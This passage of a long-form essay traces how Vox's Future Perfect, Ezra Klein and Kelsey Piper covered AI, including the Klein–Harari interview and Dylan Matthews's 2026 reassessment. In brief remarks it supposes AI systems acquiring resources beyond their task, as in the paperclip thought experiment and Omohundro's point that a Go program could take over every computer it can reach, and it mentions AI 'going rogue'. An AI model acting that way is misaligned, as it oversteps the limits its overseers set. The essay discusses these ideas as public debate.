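Piper's best-known AI reporting came later, in May 2024, when she broke the story at Vox that OpenAI was threatening to take back vested equity (shares employees had already earned) from former staff who criticised the company. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he had not known about this. A few days later, Piper reported that his signature was on company documents that gave OpenAI this power. She discussed her OpenAI coverage and how employee equity works in Complex Systems' *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*.

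Readers of the explainer had to follow a chain of reasoning about machines that did not exist. These articles were based on documents and covered a company's treatment of its own staff, so even readers who thought AI risk was nonsense could find them important. They were also relevant to safety, because people who have worked inside an AI company are among those best placed to warn the public about it.

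Vox returned to the larger argument in 2025 with *Good Robot*, a podcast series hosted by Julia Longoria. Longoria and Piper also appeared on The TED AI Show, in an episode that discussed MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the thought experiment of a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns everything it can reach into paperclips. By then Vox had its own conflict of interest to disclose, because its parent company, Vox Media, had a partnership with OpenAI.

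Piper was still at Vox in March 2025, when she discussed the Trump administration's AI policy on a Reason magazine podcast. By August she was a staff writer at The Argument. Matthews left journalism and now works for the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy.

On 15 April 2026, Matthews posted his reassessment of the 2015 article on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong. He noted that three people he had met at the conference had become important figures in AI. Chris Olah largely founded the study of what happens inside neural networks and co-founded Anthropic, Amanda Askell became responsible for the personality of Anthropic's Claude models, and Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Matthews also noted that Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 report many people had thought wildly aggressive,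 had projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, while actual investment was heading for $650 to $700 billion.

He now trusts this community much more, and his criticism of his earlier views is credible even though his employer funds work on AI safety. But his evidence is selective. He names people whose bets succeeded, and a proper test would also count the community's failed predictions. His evidence is also stronger on how important AI would become than on how dangerous it is. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj suggests that being right may have made things worse. Wiblin had raised a similar worry, about a race, with Piper in 2019.

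Matthews's explanation of his mistake resembles Klein's theory of news. In 2015 he had assumed that if AI were so important, mainstream institutions would be responding to it. Computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock. Neither was happening, so he discounted the people who were worried. In Klein's idea of path dependence, this lack of response is a reason journalists miss important subjects. Matthews reached a similar conclusion in 2026, but he attributed it to watching AI improve and did not mention Klein.

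## What Klein himself said about AI in his interviews

Klein talked about AI on his podcast, The Ezra Klein Show, well before Future Perfect existed, and mostly as a sceptic. Vox released his interview with Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens*, on 28 February 2017 and published an edited transcript on 27 March under the headline *Yuval Harari on why humans won't dominate Earth in 300 years*. Klein was still editor-in-chief, and Matthews had attacked the effective altruists' interest in AI a year and a half earlier.

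### The argument with Harari

Klein began by asking whether humans would still be the dominant actor on Earth in 200 or 300 years. Harari said absolutely not. He said people might destroy themselves first, but he thought they would more likely use bioengineering and AI to become a different kind of being, or to create one that would take over.

Klein suspected that very cerebral people, such as Harari, Elon Musk and Bill Gates, overrated their own kind of ability. He thought humans might owe their position more to cooperation than to analysis. Harari agreed that cooperation was important but argued that AI could cooperate better than people. Self-driving cars can join a single network, which human drivers cannot, and an AI doctor that discovers a treatment in Timbuktu can pass it to every other AI doctor at once.

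Klein was most interested in what a superintelligent machine would want. Animals solve problems because pain, anger and lust drive them to, and those feelings come from an urge to reproduce that computers don't have. Klein complained that people who talk about AI assume it will have "the human desire for more", so that a program that masters Go will insist on beating everyone at Monopoly and then at Guitar Hero. He didn't see why it would. Harari replied that programmers would set the motives of the first systems, but that nobody could foresee where machines would go once they were learning for themselves.

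That reply doesn't answer most of Klein's objection. Omohundro's argument, which Piper later used in her explainer, is a better reply. By that reasoning, a Go program with no goals involving Monopoly could still use every computer it could get to play better Go.

Much of the rest of the conversation was about work. Harari expected AI to leave most people with no economic or military value, a "useless class" that governments would have no reason to invest in. Klein answered that a huge share of Americans farmed in 1900 and very few did by 2000, and that the economy had replaced those plainly useful jobs with jobs like his own. He said that value is a story people tell, and that if computers drive the taxis, perhaps everyone will decide they need more yoga teachers. Harari objected that people have only physical and cognitive abilities to sell, and that machines were now competing for both.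 Klein offered a third, being good company. Harari, for example, was about to spend 60 days on a meditation retreat, though he could have read about meditation alone for free.

Harari thought computers would soon read emotions better than doctors do. He added that a taxi driver who loses his job at 50 will find it very hard to start again as a yoga teacher. This was his best point, because the change in Klein's farming example took a century.

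Klein had the stronger argument about the economy at the time. In a Big Think video, he pointed out that if robots were putting masses of people out of work, output per worker would be rising rapidly, but it was growing more slowly than in the past. He thought the American economy then had too few robots, though he allowed that they might replace workers on a mass scale someday.

In the published transcript, Klein never asked Harari whether AI might kill people on a large scale. Harari mentioned killer robots only to dismiss them as a mistake of science fiction. Klein said he worried "much more about the VR-dystopia than the AI-dystopia". By the VR-dystopia he meant a future in which people without work retreat into virtual reality. In his introduction, he conceded that he could very well be wrong about jobs and that Harari had made a good case.

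### AI's place on the show

Klein's interviews are still in the episode list of Vox's *The Gray Area with Sean Illing*, which took over his podcast feed after he left. Between late July 2016 and the end of June 2017, the show released 49 regular weekly episodes, and Harari's is the only one with AI in its title. According to the descriptions of two others, Avik Roy, a Republican health policy adviser, talked about AI doctors, and danah boyd, who studies how people use technology, explained why machine-learning algorithms reproduce human prejudices. Neither topic has much to do with catastrophe. Politics was the show's main subject that year, and many guests tried to explain Trump.

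Klein did know about the circles where people worried about AI. In December 2016 he and Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, discussed the "rationalist" bloggers, a community that overlaps with effective altruism and has long been concerned about AI. Automation also came up as one economic issue among many. Klein's interview with the economist Paul Krugman, which Vox re-ran as *ICYMI* (2019), covered it along with taxes, net neutrality, health care and basic incomes.

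All 49 of those episodes came out before Future Perfect opened, so they can't show whether the section later affected Klein's choice of guests. The Gray Area's *Toby Ord on existential risk, Donald Trump, and thinking in probabilities* (2020), released on 9 April, came much closer to Future Perfect's concerns. Klein spent nearly an hour and a half with Ord, a philosopher who estimates in his book *The Precipice* that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years is 1 in 6. Ord attributes the largest part of that risk to AI, at about 1 in 10.

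The episode's description doesn't mention AI. It introduces Ord's book through the coronavirus, which had just reminded people that unlikely disasters happen. It also raises a question Klein had been dwelling on, which was whether Trump, by stoking tension with China during a pandemic, was an existential risk or at least a factor in one. Ord and Klein may well have discussed AI, since it is so prominent in the book. But Klein didn't use it to attract listeners, which suggests that AI had a small place in his show.

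### The subjects he pressed

Klein gave pandemics much more attention than AI. In 2015 he made a long Vox video with Gates about the next respiratory pandemic. He later told 80,000 Hours that it had drawn millions of views. Vox also made a Netflix episode on pandemics, and on its launch day Future Perfect published an article on epidemics by Ron Klain and Klein's interview with Gates, their second piece together. When Klein looked back on his work with Gates in 2021, he mentioned only the pandemic video. In March 2020, according to The Gray Area, he released three coronavirus episodes in eight days, the first of them with Klain.

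Klein was just as persistent about animals. "I talk a lot about animal suffering issues on this podcast," he wrote to introduce an interview with Bruce Friedrich, whose Good Food Institute promotes plant-based and cell-based meat. Vox re-ran the interview in January 2021. Two months later, Klein told 80,000 Hours that he wanted Congress to put $5 billion or $10 billion over ten years into research on cell-based meat, through the National Science Foundation or the National Institutes of Health. He wanted public funding so that rival companies could all use the findings.

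Klein said that society should prepare for AI and think about what kinds of regulation it wanted, which was less definite than his proposal for meat. Someone who had spent years pressing for coverage of AI risk would probably have had an equally detailed proposal for AI.

Klein also drew a lesson from Covid that is relevant to AI, although he didn't apply it to AI himself. Vox had warned about a pandemic for years but didn't immediately recognize that Covid was the kind it had warned about. Reporters called the experts, as they are trained to do, and many of the experts played it down. Klein thought that journalism is built to get 19 out of 20 things right, and that it fails badly on the twentieth because the experts are failing too. Other people get three, four or five unusual things right and a great many wrong. He didn't know what rule a young reporter could use to decide when to trust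 them.

Editors have the same difficulty with people who warn about AI. Klein had concluded that if everybody, himself included, expects a disaster, he should act as though he believes it. His example was antibiotic resistance. Wiblin had also mentioned AI going "off the rails" in his question, but Klein did not address that part.

### Too much coverage of catastrophe

By 2021 Klein had moved somewhat from the position he had defended against Harari. He told 80,000 Hours that AI capable of taking a lot of jobs was coming and in some respects had already arrived. He said he went back and forth on the larger question. Wiblin asked whether people might one day regret having argued about Trump while GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator at the time, was turning out to be a step towards machines that could replace human workers. Klein defended the coverage of Trump but otherwise agreed, and said he worried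 a lot about "missing the thread of our own era".

But Klein thought the catastrophic side of AI got too much coverage compared with what AI might do over the next 20 years. He thought this was because readers found it entertaining. They loved reading about existential risk from AI, which he compared to reading the news stories that come before the events of the *Terminator* films. He added that he did not mean the problem got too much funding.

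This complaint is odd, because Klein had helped start a section that covered AI catastrophe and was proud of it in the same conversation. He said he read Future Perfect every day, and he didn't count it among the offenders. But Piper's explainer was about the subject he thought was overdone.

Klein's complaint makes sense if he wanted both more coverage of AI and a different balance within it. He believed that journalists neglected AI because few of them had it as a beat, and that the little they did write tended to be about the most exciting part. On that view, Future Perfect's articles on catastrophe were not a mistake, but somebody also needed to write about work, inequality and regulation. He offered no count of articles to support his impression of the balance.

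Klein had also never promised to share all the priorities he wanted the section's writers to work from. His remark about AI coverage is fairly good evidence that he did not set the section's position on it. An editor who had commissioned the explainer as a personal cause would be unlikely to say two years later that the press had overdone the subject.

Klein preferred to focus on the next 20 years partly for tactical reasons. He said that people who are suffering now get angry when someone tells them how good life will be in a century, and that advocates need a view of the next five or ten years in which those people can see themselves. He thought AI could produce enormous inequality in 10 or 15 years, or could help a lot of people quickly. He was surprised that effective altruists spent so little time on AI and jobs. Wiblin replied that people worried about AI's immediate effects and people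 worried about its distant effects had recently found that their research overlapped, and he recommended Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*. Klein said that everyone he trusted had recommended it and that he still needed to read it.

Klein had another theory that might have made him wary of publicity for AI risk, though he did not apply it to AI himself. He thought activists often make a mistake by seeking attention for their cause, because once national politicians take up an issue, the parties take sides and nothing passes. To avoid this, Obama kept quiet about immigration reform in his second term so that Republican senators could lead on it. The theory applies less to a Vox article than to a presidential speech, but it gives some support to Piper's fear that public attention could lead to the wrong laws.

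### Putting numbers on disaster

Apart from his complaint about "mathematical blackmail", Klein said he had no real critique of longtermism. He was more critical of attaching probabilities to disasters. He granted that there is some discipline in making a table like Ord's, because the author has to commit himself. But he thought "1 in 30" persuades readers more than "a low but real chance", even when it reflects no more knowledge.

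Klein had seen people in government make up probabilities, such as 20% or 70%, when Larry Summers, the economist who advised Obama, asked colleagues how likely a claim was. Klein thought bloggers did something similar when they labelled 5,000 words of aggressive argument as 60% certain. The label should make readers more careful, but many will conclude that such a scrupulous writer must be right.

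Klein's alternative, "a low but real chance," could mean 1 in 30 or 1 in 3,000, and a government should spend very different sums on the two. With a number, readers can at least see what the author means and disagree with it. Klein's objection is strongest for estimates that nobody can ever check, such as the probability of human extinction. By contrast, when Piper and Matthews put probabilities on their predictions for 2019, readers could score them a year later.

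Klein was open to thinking in probabilities. He praised an early article on the coronavirus by Vox's Julia Belluz as great probabilistic coverage. As he remembered it, the article set out four ways the outbreak could become a pandemic and four ways it might not. Such coverage shows readers that the outcome is uncertain without claiming to know the odds, and it would suit AI risk well.

### At The New York Times

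In the same 2021 interview, Klein said Future Perfect was meant partly to balance stories with emotional immediacy against those that would matter in 10 or 15 years, and that he was trying to do the same in the columns he wrote for his new job. He credited the section's approach to choosing subjects but did not trace any particular opinion about AI to the section.

Klein soon spent more time on the subject. In June 2021 he interviewed Christian, whose book he had said he needed to read, and a week later Sam Altman of OpenAI. In March 2023 he interviewed Piper, who had by then covered AI for more than four years, about how to prepare for it.

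A few weeks later, Klein invited questions from listeners, and he noted on 7 April that they were overwhelmingly about AI. In the resulting episode, *Why A.I. Might Not Take Your Job or Supercharge the Economy*, he was less worried about an AI going rogue than about the incentives of the companies and countries building it. That fits his earlier scepticism about machines with a will of their own. It is also close to one of Piper's arguments in her explainer, that the least careful developer could endanger everyone.

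His sense of urgency had grown by March 2025, when he interviewed Ben Buchanan, a former Biden White House adviser on AI. Klein told listeners who doubted that artificial general intelligence was coming to question that belief, and added that it wasn't clear what preparing for it would involve. He discussed the federal government's preparations again in *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda*, a Conversations with Tyler interview about his book with Derek Thompson. That December, in The Last Invention's *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I.* (2025), he discussed what role government should play in shaping AI and which of its disruptions mattered most.
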